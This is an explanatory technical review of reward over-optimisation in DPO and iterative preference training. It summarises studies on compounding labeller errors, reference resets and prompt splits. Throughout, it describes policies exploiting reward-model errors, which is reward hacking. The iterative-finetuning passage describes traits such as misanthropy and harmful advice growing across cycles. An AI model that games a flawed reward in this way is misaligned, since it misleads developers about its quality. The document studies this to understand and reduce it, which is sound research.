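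Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a follow-up by some of DPO's developers, looked for the same rise and fall. They compared three losses. If m is the implicit reward gap between the preferred answer and the other one, the losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(m), which always falls a little further as the gap widens.
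- SLiC: max(0, 1 − m), which stops pushing once the gap reaches 1.
- IPO: (m − 1)², which pushes the gap towards 1 and pulls it back if it overshoots.

They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models. For each size and loss, they tried seven values of β, which gave seven different KL budgets. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, saving checkpoints along the way. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

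With all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Under the looser KL budgets, most runs did best after a quarter of the data, about 23,000 pairs, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter models reached high KL values with poor results and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest models were the most robust.

Performance declined less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC, and IPO's policy moved less far for the same β. IPO showed little or no over-optimisation with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though its loss falls to zero for any pair with a wide enough gap. Preventing over-optimisation may require a loss that pulls the policy back rather than one that only stops pushing it.

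The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as their curve, so the fit is not strong evidence for their particular formula. With 256 prompts, the sampling error on a win rate is about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints means little. The result is convincing because the same shape recurred across losses and model sizes, and again with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

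Length explained only part of the problem. Smaller models and tighter KL budgets produced implicit rewards that tracked length more closely. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed how win rate varied with KL, but win rate still fell at high KL, possibly by more than without the penalty.

### What the loss leaves unconstrained

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss constraining the model too little. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in each pair in the dataset.

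Suppose DPO trains on the single pair A over D, and the reference model gives A 10% of the time and D 20%. One trained policy might give A 30% of the time, D 3%, and otherwise B or C. Another might give A 3% of the time, D 0.3%, and the terrible essay E almost 97% of the time. Both policies change the ratio of A to D from 1:2 to 10:1, so they have the same implicit reward gap of β log 20 (about 3 when β = 1) and exactly the same DPO loss.

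The formal version treats each pair as one constraint on a vector with an entry for every possible prompt and answer. There are far more entries than pairs, so many policies can fit the data equally well. The proof that some exact minima of the loss favour unseen answers needs a further condition, which conflicting preferences can satisfy. For example, if one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and the reference model gives them equal probability, every policy that keeps the two equally likely has the minimum loss. One such policy gives each answer a probability of one half, and another puts nearly all the probability on a third answer that nobody has judged.

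The researchers used a toy problem to check that this can happen in training. The problem was a small tree of choices in which they could calculate the probability of every path. They trained a small neural network on three example paths and then on a single preference between two paths. With all three losses, a large share of the probability moved to paths outside the data.

Real models show the same movement. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers fell steadily during DPO training. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers must have become more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, both answers could become less likely even as the gap between them widened.

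A drop in the probability of the preferred answers isn't harmful in itself. A model cannot improve on the answers in its dataset without moving some probability to other answers, and Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first while the preferred answers lost probability. But nobody has labelled the answers that gain probability, so their quality depends on how the network generalises.

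Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the KL penalty built into DPO does not prevent the drift. For small gaps, the loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

The linear term widens the gap and the squared term restrains it. If the current policy wrote the answers, the squared term has the same effect on average as a KL penalty. If the reference model wrote them, the squared term restrains the policy only on answers that the reference model tends to write. This restraint weakens as the policy moves away from the reference model, which is when it is most needed.

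Their experiment also shows that over-optimisation in DPO doesn't require a flawed labeller. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries and used the same reward model to label the pairs and grade the results, so the labels were correct by the standard of the final test. With a loose penalty (β = 0.01), DPO and most of the published remedies still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined.

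Weighting each pair by how likely the current policy is to write its answers prevented the decline at that setting. These weights shrink as the policy's outputs move away from the dataset, so fewer and fewer pairs affect the model. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the method works partly as automatic early stopping.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, relate the coverage problem to how much data DPO needs. The amount depends on a sum over answers, where each term is the squared probability that a policy gives the answer, divided by the answer's probability in the data. If the salty-sea data come from the starting model, the sum is about 10 for a policy that always gives answer A and 1,000 for one that always gives E. The theoretical guarantee for DPO depends on the worst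 policy the model could represent, so the relevant figure is 1,000. Guarantees for methods that discount poorly covered answers depend on the policy they aim to match, so the relevant figure is 10 if that policy always gives A.

One proposed method trains several DPO models on separate parts of the dataset and favours answers to which they all assign high probability. With enough models, win rates rose and then levelled off, whereas win rates under ordinary DPO declined.

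Another explanation is based on the shape of the loss. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes it to the work that introduced TR-DPO, a DPO variant. The DPO loss flattens as the gap m grows, with a curvature of 0.25 at m = 0, about 0.045 at m = 3 and almost nothing at m = 10. On this account, the flattening causes the decline, and the remedy is to keep updating the reference model, which makes the gaps small again. The two explanations are compatible, since a flat loss also does little to keep the policy from drifting.

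### Overfitting or over-optimisation?

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes DPO's problem as overfitting to the training dataset. It reserves the term "over-optimisation" for reinforcement learning, where the policy explores and finds answers that the reward model scores too highly.

If that were right, the implicit reward should get worse at ranking held-out pairs as the model declines. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's win rate and how accurately its implicit reward ranked the pairs. The loss was no better at predicting win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

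*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) helps explain why. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preferences, using base models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two were equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. On pairs from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons between them, and the implicit one was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at worst. The implicit model did worse both when the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) and when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the answers.

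The implicit reward is inaccurate on unfamiliar answers, including those the trained policy has begun to write. Held-out pairs from the same source contain no such answers, so they don't reveal the problem, although they would reveal ordinary overfitting. The problem is therefore closer to over-optimisation, but poor generalisation by the implicit reward is part of the cause.

Developers therefore cannot rely on validation loss to decide when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion on a larger scale in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, training Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. The rank correlation between validation loss and quality was only 0.10 on fixed benchmarks and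 0.18 on chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, the setting with the best validation loss had the worst chat quality.

The implicit reward gap can mislead too. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO settings and found that a model could have a large gap and still lose behaviour that had been correct before training. A more useful warning sign was that the preferred answer had become less likely than under the reference model. But preferred answers also become less likely while a model is improving, so this sign may not carry over to other tasks.

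### How soon the decline begins

Over-optimisation can take longer than a quarter of an epoch to appear. When Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on a general instruction dataset, DPO win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. In *Antislop* (2025), which trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid overused phrases, DPO caused substantial damage once the model ranked more than 40% of the training pairs correctly. Raising β to 1 reduced the damage but also made the model worse at avoiding the phrases.

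β alone does not determine the timing. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best overall setting on their main dataset used β = 0.01, the smallest value they tried, at every model size. That looks like an invitation to over-optimise, but the learning rate also limits how far a model moves. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a good setting put DPO 176 Elo points above the starting model (a 73% win rate), and the worst settings left it below the starting model. They trained only once with each setting, so some of the spread may be chance.

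*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives a reason why a smaller β need not mean a larger move. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when its gradient falls below some small value τ. The log-probability gap that DPO reaches is then

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

With τ = 0.001, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the gap from about 46 to about 220. Lowering β further to 0.002 reduces the gap to zero because the initial gradient is too weak.

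The early declines matter most for iterative training. In runs by Rafailov and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, models got worse partway through their first pass over a single dataset. Repeated pairs cannot have caused this, so a developer who uses each pair only once can still train for too long. Short trial runs offer some protection. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training predicted the final ranking fairly well, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.90, as long as they scored the models' answers rather than the loss.

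## What happens when the rounds are repeated

A second round of preference training starts where the first one left off, often with the same labeller. It can exploit the same labeller mistakes again, as well as reinforce what the labeller got right. Whether the mistakes outgrow the improvements depends mainly on the reference model, whether the labeller changes between rounds, and the checkpoint from which each round starts.

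### How a labeller's error compounds

Exact optimisation turns a reference model into a policy by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant for the prompt. If that policy becomes the next reference and the labeller stays the same, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After T rounds the policy is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(T\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

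where π₀ is the original model. A single round with a penalty of β/T has the same solution. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, state this result, and *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) contains the same derivation. If the original model stays the reference throughout, every round poses the same problem and has the same solution, so ten rounds lead to the same policy as one.

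Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt and starts by giving each half the time. The worse answer's true reward is 1 point lower, but the labeller overrates it by 1.5 points and so prefers it by 0.5. With β = 1, one round multiplies the odds of the worse answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Three rounds with a moving reference multiply them by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The table shows how often the model gives the worse answer with this labeller and with one that makes no mistakes.

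| Rounds | Biased labeller, moving reference | Biased labeller, fixed reference | Accurate labeller, moving reference | Accurate labeller, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 82% | 62% | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 99% | 62% | under 0.1% | 27% |

A fixed reference limits the damage from the labeller's mistake to what one round can do, though it doesn't correct the mistake. It also limits the benefit of an accurate labeller in the same way.

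The biased labeller ranks the two answers in the wrong order, so the model gets worse from the first round. A decline that begins only after several rounds happens only if the labeller is right about common answers and wrong about rare ones, like the one that overrated the 2,000-word essay E about the salty sea. With β = 5 and a moving reference, the average gold reward on that prompt rises from 0.55 to 1.11 over the first six rounds, then falls to 0.68 by the tenth, when the model writes the essay 24% of the time. The proxy reward rises in every round. Each round moves the policy less than 0.03 nats from the one before, so a developer who checked only the size of each step would see nothing unusual, but after ten rounds the policy is 1.8 nats from the original model.

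The turning point has a simple description. Let a = T/β stand for the total amount of optimisation so far, and let g be the gold reward. Along the path of policies π_a ∝ π₀ exp(a r),

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_a}(r) \ge 0, \qquad \frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_a}(g, r)$$

The left-hand equation, which also appears in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, means that the proxy reward can never fall along this path. The right-hand equation comes from the same calculation for the gold reward. The model keeps improving as long as the labeller tends to give higher scores to the better of the model's current answers. In the salty-sea example, that stops being true shortly after the sixth round, because essay E has become common enough to reverse the correlation. A labeller's accuracy on the first round's answers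 is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy in the fifth, and a developer deciding whether to run another round should have people check the labeller's rankings of the latest model's answers.

### Fixed and refreshed labellers

If the developer trains a new reward model in every round, the exponent becomes the sum of the rounds' rewards, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β. The sum includes each reward model's errors as well as the true rewards, though the errors may partly cancel.

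In the two-answer example, if each round's reward model has its own error on the worse answer, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, the better answer's true lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while the accumulated error typically grows only in proportion to √T. The chance that the worse answer is more common than at the start is 25% after one round, 12% after three and 2% after nine. With a fixed labeller, the first round's error recurs in every later round, so the chance stays at 25%, and in those cases the worse answer becomes more common with each round.

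The errors cancel only if they are roughly independent from round to round. Researchers in general reinforcement learning have studied this condition closely because many of their algorithms also use a KL penalty against the previous policy. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) notes that the summed errors cancel only under specific conditions and that errors are typically large early in learning, so it strengthens the KL penalty in rounds with larger errors. *StaQ* (2025) points out that successive rounds often share a network and overlapping data, which correlates their errors. In an experiment with exact policy updates in simple environments, the average of recent errors became smaller than the latest error as training went on, so the errors still partly cancelled.

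Preference training has the same sources of correlation, since successive reward models often start from the same base model and learn from pooled comparisons. It also has a worse one, because the same group of people may supply all the labels. If those people like long answers, every new reward model will learn to reward them, and the error will compound just as it would with a fixed labeller.

A refreshed labeller also learns from the answers the current model writes, an advantage that doesn't depend on averaging. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a bad but overrated answer like essay E, and the developer collects two answers to each prompt. The starting model writes E once in a thousand attempts, so the first batch of comparisons contains about two examples. After one round at β = 1, E makes up 2.2% of the answers, and the next batch contains about 45. If the annotators can see that E is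 bad, the next reward model has enough examples to learn this. A fixed labeller gives E the same score however common it becomes.

### Why real training departs from the arithmetic

The derivation assumes that every round reaches the exact optimum, but real training doesn't. The difference is clear when the labeller makes almost no mistakes. Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, using rewards from an automatic checker, and replaced the reference with the current policy every 160 updates during an 8,000-update run. This raised the average score on five benchmarks to 46.6%, compared with 33.0% when the reference stayed fixed.

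Compounding seems to contribute to that result, but it can't be the whole explanation. β was 0.01, and with rewards of 0 and 1, a single exact round at that setting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰. A model at the fixed-reference optimum would already answer correctly almost every time on any problem the starting model had a realistic chance of solving. The run that scored 33% evidently stopped far short of its optimum, and replacing the reference helped training get further in practice.

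With an imperfect reward model, the derivation suggests the opposite result, because resetting the reference weakens the total penalty and should make over-optimisation worse. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a proxy reward model on preference data labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model, then trained the policies against the proxy with a variant of GRPO. They showed that the optimum after i resets is the same as the optimum with a penalty of β/i. But when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets and with a range of fixed penalties, no fixed penalty matched the gold score that resets achieved.

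Resets brought large gains in three of the four models tested. Judged by the gold model, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. The figures were 76.4% and 68.5% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 70.2% and 54.1% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Resets made no real difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.0% against 82.5%).

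Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the path the policy takes during training. After each reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradients are large. Once the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the reward model becomes more accurate on the answers the policy is giving. They argue that a very high score that disappears when an answer changes slightly is often a reward model error, and that long training between resets steers the policy away from these narrow peaks. The next phase then starts where the reward model is more reliable. Their measurements during training fit this explanation, but their formal argument treats answers as points in a continuous space, and text is discrete.

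Resets did not always have this advantage. On general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, they did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for the two larger ones. The paper's own method, which penalises large gradients directly, beat both. A moving reference can therefore do better than the derivation suggests, but a developer can't rely on it.

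There is less evidence for DPO, and the recommendations conflict with the arithmetic. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, either by blending in a little of the current policy at every step or by replacing the reference with the current policy after a set number of steps. It attributes the gains to less over-optimisation. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains image-and-text models on progressively harder examples, gives a practical reason for resetting the reference. When the policy is far from the reference, the KL penalty can be large or the gradients close to zero, and a reset returns the penalty to zero at the start of each stage.

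These arguments and the compounding result can both be right, because the arguments are about how smoothly training runs and the result is about where it ends up if it runs long enough. Resetting the reference lets the loss pull the policy back towards its latest reference again, but the loss no longer ties the policy to the original model. Resetting seems to have made little difference in the summarisation experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, where TR-DPO and ordinary DPO finished within two percentage points of each other on all four models.

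### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

The most thorough experiment on repeated rounds with a refreshed labeller is the four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human annotators and supplied the gold scores. In each round, the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy on its choices, then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

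The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policy could move very far. In the first round, gold scores collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model, and fell below zero. By the fourth round this no longer happened if each round had restarted from the original fine-tuned model. The proxy and gold scores also grew closer from round to round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design tested.

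Pooling every round's comparisons had the clearest advantage over using the latest batch, or a mixed sample of the same size, between 50 and 200 nats. Part of the reason may be the amount of data. At 1,000 comparisons a round, four rounds provide 4,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 do little better than chance. But quantity can't explain everything, because the runs that used only the latest data also avoided the collapse, with no more comparisons in the fourth round than in the first. Comparisons between the latest policy's answers were evidently more useful than the same number between the original model's answers.

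Combining the reward models from all rounds worked less well than pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their weights was no better overall than using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round. The larger reward models also generally led to better gold scores.

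In the comparison most relevant to prompts, which used the mixed samples, excluding repeated instructions from the reward model's data gave a slight advantage between 100 and 250 nats and otherwise made little difference. The policy's prompts came from a separate pool of 20,000 instructions in every round, and no experiment tested fresh prompts against reused ones for the policy. A policy might be more sensitive to repeats than a reward model, because it can settle on a stock answer to a prompt it sees repeatedly.

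There is reason to expect worse results with human annotators. In the simulation, the same model supplied both the preferences and the gold scores, so the annotator was right by definition and each new reward model could correct the last one's errors. Mistakes shared by real annotators would have survived all four rounds, and none of the experiment's scores would have revealed them.

### The starting checkpoint

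Wolf and colleagues also varied the checkpoint that each round of PPO started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When the policy continued from its latest version, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this to prolonged optimisation, which had made the policy's answers less varied and left later rounds with little to learn from. A similar design that restarted each time, with rewards learned from a sample of all the rounds' comparisons, improved in every round.

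One compromise is to start each round from a blend of the weights from the beginning and end of the previous round. In the experiments, performance with this method improved steadily on average, and more so with larger reward models. It did not rescue runs that had over-optimised badly, so a better reward model doesn't automatically repair a policy that a worse one has damaged.

When training restarts from the original model, each round has to redo the earlier rounds' progress, and the policy can move only as far from that model as one round of training takes it. In the continuing runs, the KL penalty also measured distance from each round's starting point, so the reference changed together with the checkpoint. But at that coefficient, the penalty for a policy 200 nats away is only 0.02 points of reward, so the checkpoint probably mattered much more than the reference.

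The checkpoint matters in practice because training stops before it reaches the optimum. In theory, the optimum depends only on the reference, the rewards and β, so the checkpoint would make no difference if training got there. A study of models trained repeatedly on their own answers shows the checkpoint's effect more clearly.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests whether a behavioural tendency grows when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. (An idempotent operation changes nothing further when repeated.) The DPO experiments first used 100 preference pairs to give a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a trait, such as "lucky", a superstitious optimism, or "bliss", a mystical and gushing manner. In every later cycle, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones, usually for between 40 and 160 pairs,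 and nobody compared the answers for quality. This imitates users who always prefer the newer model, an extreme case of a fixed labeller with a consistent bias.

When each cycle continued from the last checkpoint, the traits grew. The lucky and blissful models became more so over a wide range of settings, and in some runs they reached an extreme and stayed there. Misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely grew. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed the same, except in a set of runs with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, where the trait strengthened until the second cycle and then stopped.

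All these runs drew on the same collection of open-ended prompts, so a difference in prompts can't explain the contrast. Nor can the theory of exact optimisation. For pairs built this way, the DPO loss has the solution

$$\pi_j \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π_j is the model after cycle j. Their values of β ran from 0.025 to 0.4, so the exponent was between 2.5 and 40. Even with a restart, where the reference is π₀, the exact solution would exaggerate the previous model's departures from the original in every cycle. Real training made one pass over a small number of pairs at a low learning rate, which moves a model only a short way. A restarted model covers the same short distance each time, and a continuing model adds the distances up. The exception fits this explanation, since a larger dataset and a learning rate that doesn't decay both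 allow a longer move.

The damage was hard to see in the usual measurements. The judge, GPT-4o mini, still rated most of the changed models as coherent. But in one DPO run the average sentence had become much shorter by the fourth cycle, and a blissful model's answers read as strings of brief, repetitive reassurances. In the lucky runs, the researchers also estimated how many plausible next words the model had at each step. That number rose along with the trait, so the models were not narrowing to a single stock answer. It dropped sharply only in the three runs that became incoherent.

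Replacing the original model's answers with those from two cycles earlier didn't stop the growth. So a developer who refreshes both sides of every preference pair can still strengthen a trait if the newer answers show more of it and win the comparison. The researchers recommend limiting how many consecutive cycles build on each other's checkpoints. Their evidence comes from small datasets and twelve test prompts per trait, and the DPO experiments mostly used a single 4-billion-parameter model.

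Neither this study nor the simulation by Wolf and colleagues tested Dong and colleagues' method, in which training continues from the latest model but the penalty measures distance from the original. In theory, the optimum then stays fixed as long as the labeller does. In practice, each round can bring the model closer to that optimum, which is useful if the labeller is accurate there and harmful if it isn't.

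### Three rounds of DPO on the same prompts

Fu and Xue tested the setup that should be most prone to compounding, where the reference model changes every round and the prompts stay the same. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for three rounds with β = 0.1 and one pass over the data per round. The prompts came from 12,000 examples in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. After each round, the current model wrote new answers to them, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, ranked the answers. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10% of the pairs to imitate annotator mistakes.

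GPT-4.1 nano compared each model's answers with those of the starting model. The win rate rose from 56.8% after the first round to 61.5% after the second, then fell to 59.7% after the third. That final drop isn't convincing on its own, because the sampling error on a win rate over 1,000 test prompts is about 1.5 points. But other measurements fell further. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%. A length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1 nano's own answers dropped from 28.7% to 23.4%.

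They repeated the experiment with different proportions of swapped labels, which makes it more informative about the cause.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Every run used the same prompts in all three rounds, and with clean labels the model was still improving in the third. Reusing prompts for three rounds was therefore not enough to make the model worse. No run used fresh prompts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have raised the scores or prevented the decline in the noisy runs.

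The bottom two rows roughly match what compounding would produce. When the researchers swapped half the labels, the pairs carried no information about quality, and the model hardly changed. When they swapped 70%, most pairs favoured the worse answer, and the model got worse in each round.

The 10% and 30% rows are harder to explain. If the labeller always ranks a pair the same way and a random tenth of its labels are wrong, the exact DPO solution still favours the right answer, by an implicit reward gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Random mistakes should therefore slow the improvement without reversing it, and since the researchers drew new mistakes in every round, they should also have partly averaged out. The model may instead have fitted the particular wrong labels in its finite dataset, or drifted towards answers that no pair covered, as DPO models do even when the labels are correct.

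Fu and Xue call UltraRM the gold reward, but it isn't independent, since it also produced the training labels. Its held-out score measures how well the policy learned the labeller's preferences on new prompts. If the policy had been exploiting UltraRM's errors, this score should have kept rising while GPT-4.1 nano's verdicts became less favourable. Instead, the UltraRM score fell too, from 0.621 after the second round to 0.589 after the third. The third-round decline in this experiment therefore looks more like overfitting to noisy pairs, or the drift just described, than exploitation of the reward model.

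Fu and Xue proposed a remedy, TPMM-DPO, that does not change the prompts or the labeller. It averages the model weights of the checkpoints produced so far and uses the result as the next reference, instead of the latest policy. It trains only the proportion given to each checkpoint on the preference data, with an extra term that discourages putting everything on one checkpoint. After three rounds at 10% noise, the win rate was 68.4%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary iterative DPO and 63.7% for an equal average of the checkpoints. Without the extra term, the method tended to select a single checkpoint, and the final win rate was 63.0%.

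The compounding formula suggests one reason why this could help. Averaging a model's weights is only loosely similar to averaging its log-probabilities, but averaging log-probabilities is easy to analyse. If each round's reference is the equal average of the log-probabilities of all earlier policies, including the original model, the total optimisation after T rounds is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)/β, compared with T/β for a moving reference. In the two-answer example, the worse answer's share after three rounds would be 71%, compared with 82% for a moving reference, and would take ten rounds to reach 81%. The reference still moves, so the model can continue to improve, but errors accumulate much more slowly.

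Slower accumulation can't be the only benefit, though, because the merged reference raised the third-round win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% even with no swapped labels. A method that only held the model back should not have helped there. Averaging checkpoints may also produce a better reference model, as it often does in other kinds of training. The method helped little at high noise. After three rounds, the win rate was 50.1% with half the labels swapped and 46.4% with 70% swapped, so in the latter case the model still finished below its starting point.

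In the same experiment, a variant of DPO called rDPO, which adjusts the loss for the rate of wrong labels, reached 65.9% at 10% noise. It beat all three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO without changing the prompts.

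## How prompts are chosen for each round in practice

Fu and Xue gave their model the same 12,000 prompts in every round, but the best-known recipes for iterative DPO use fresh prompts each time. Developers give different reasons for this, and some give none. Several of these reasons have little to do with overfitting, and some are arguments for new answers rather than new prompts.

### The three-way split

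Snorkel AI took its prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 instructions, and ignored the answers that came with them. In each of three rounds, the current model generated five answers to each prompt in a different set of 20,000. PairRM, a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters, ranked the answers. Snorkel then used DPO to train the model on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt, and started the next round with the result. The company called the model a quick demonstration, and didn't explain in its model card why it used different prompts in each round.

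Wu and colleagues copied the split a few months later. They cited overfitting, but they also wanted a fair comparison with Snorkel's model, which required using the same prompts in the same order. Dong and colleagues also used three sets of 20,000 prompts. Two years later, *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopted the split from Wu and colleagues, again "to prevent overfitting". So the practice spread partly because each team wanted results it could compare with the last team's.

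Splitting the prompts across rounds also reduces sampling, although none of these teams mentions this advantage. A developer with 60,000 prompts who trains on a different third in each of three rounds samples answers to 60,000 prompts in total. Using all 60,000 in every round would triple the sampling, and using the same 20,000 three times would take as much sampling as the split but leave 40,000 prompts unused.

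### SPPO: new prompts and a different loss

Wu and colleagues kept Snorkel's set-up and changed the loss. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), treats training as a game between two policies that each try to give the better answer. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when preferences run in cycles. Each round aims for

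$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

where P(y ≻ π_t | x) is the chance that answer y beats an answer from the current model, and η plays the part of 1/β. This is the compounding update with a moving reference, except that the reward is a win rate against an opponent that changes every round. The training loss is the squared distance from an approximate version of this target:

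$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

Unlike DPO, SPPO gives each answer its own target, so the preferred answer should become more likely and the other one less likely.

The experiments used the five sampled answers to represent the current model. An answer that is certain to beat the other four has an estimated win rate of 0.9, because it also ties with itself. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so the target for that answer is a rise of 400 nats in its log-probability. But an answer that starts with a log-probability of −200 can gain at most 200 nats. Training can't reach many of these targets, so the learning rate and the stopping point determine how far the model moves.

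The learning-rate schedule covered 18 passes over the data, but in each round they carried forward the checkpoint from the end of the first pass, after roughly 310 updates. They also ran iterative DPO and IPO for comparison, changing only the loss. Because each round used fresh prompts and a single pass, each model saw a prompt only once in three rounds, paired with answers it had recently written. Both choices prevent repetition, so these runs can't separate their effects.

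The table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 17.11%, and its answers averaged 1,676 characters.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answer length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |

Two of the three methods ended with lower scores than they had after the first round, although every round used new prompts. The sampling error on 805 prompts is about 1.5 points, so the 1.9-point drop in DPO's last round is weak evidence on its own. But in the same round, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 40.0% to 32.3%, a drop much too large to be due to chance. IPO's accuracy on the same test fell 6 points over its last two rounds.

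SPPO's scores did not always improve either. Its average over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard (which includes GSM8K) went from 66.67 to 66.75 and then 66.40. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, it scored 7.51 before training, 7.21 after the first round and 7.59 after the third. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, it improved in every round, from 12.6% before training to 23.3%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, SPPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 22.92% to 31.73%, 35.15% and 38.77%, and its leaderboard average also rose each time.

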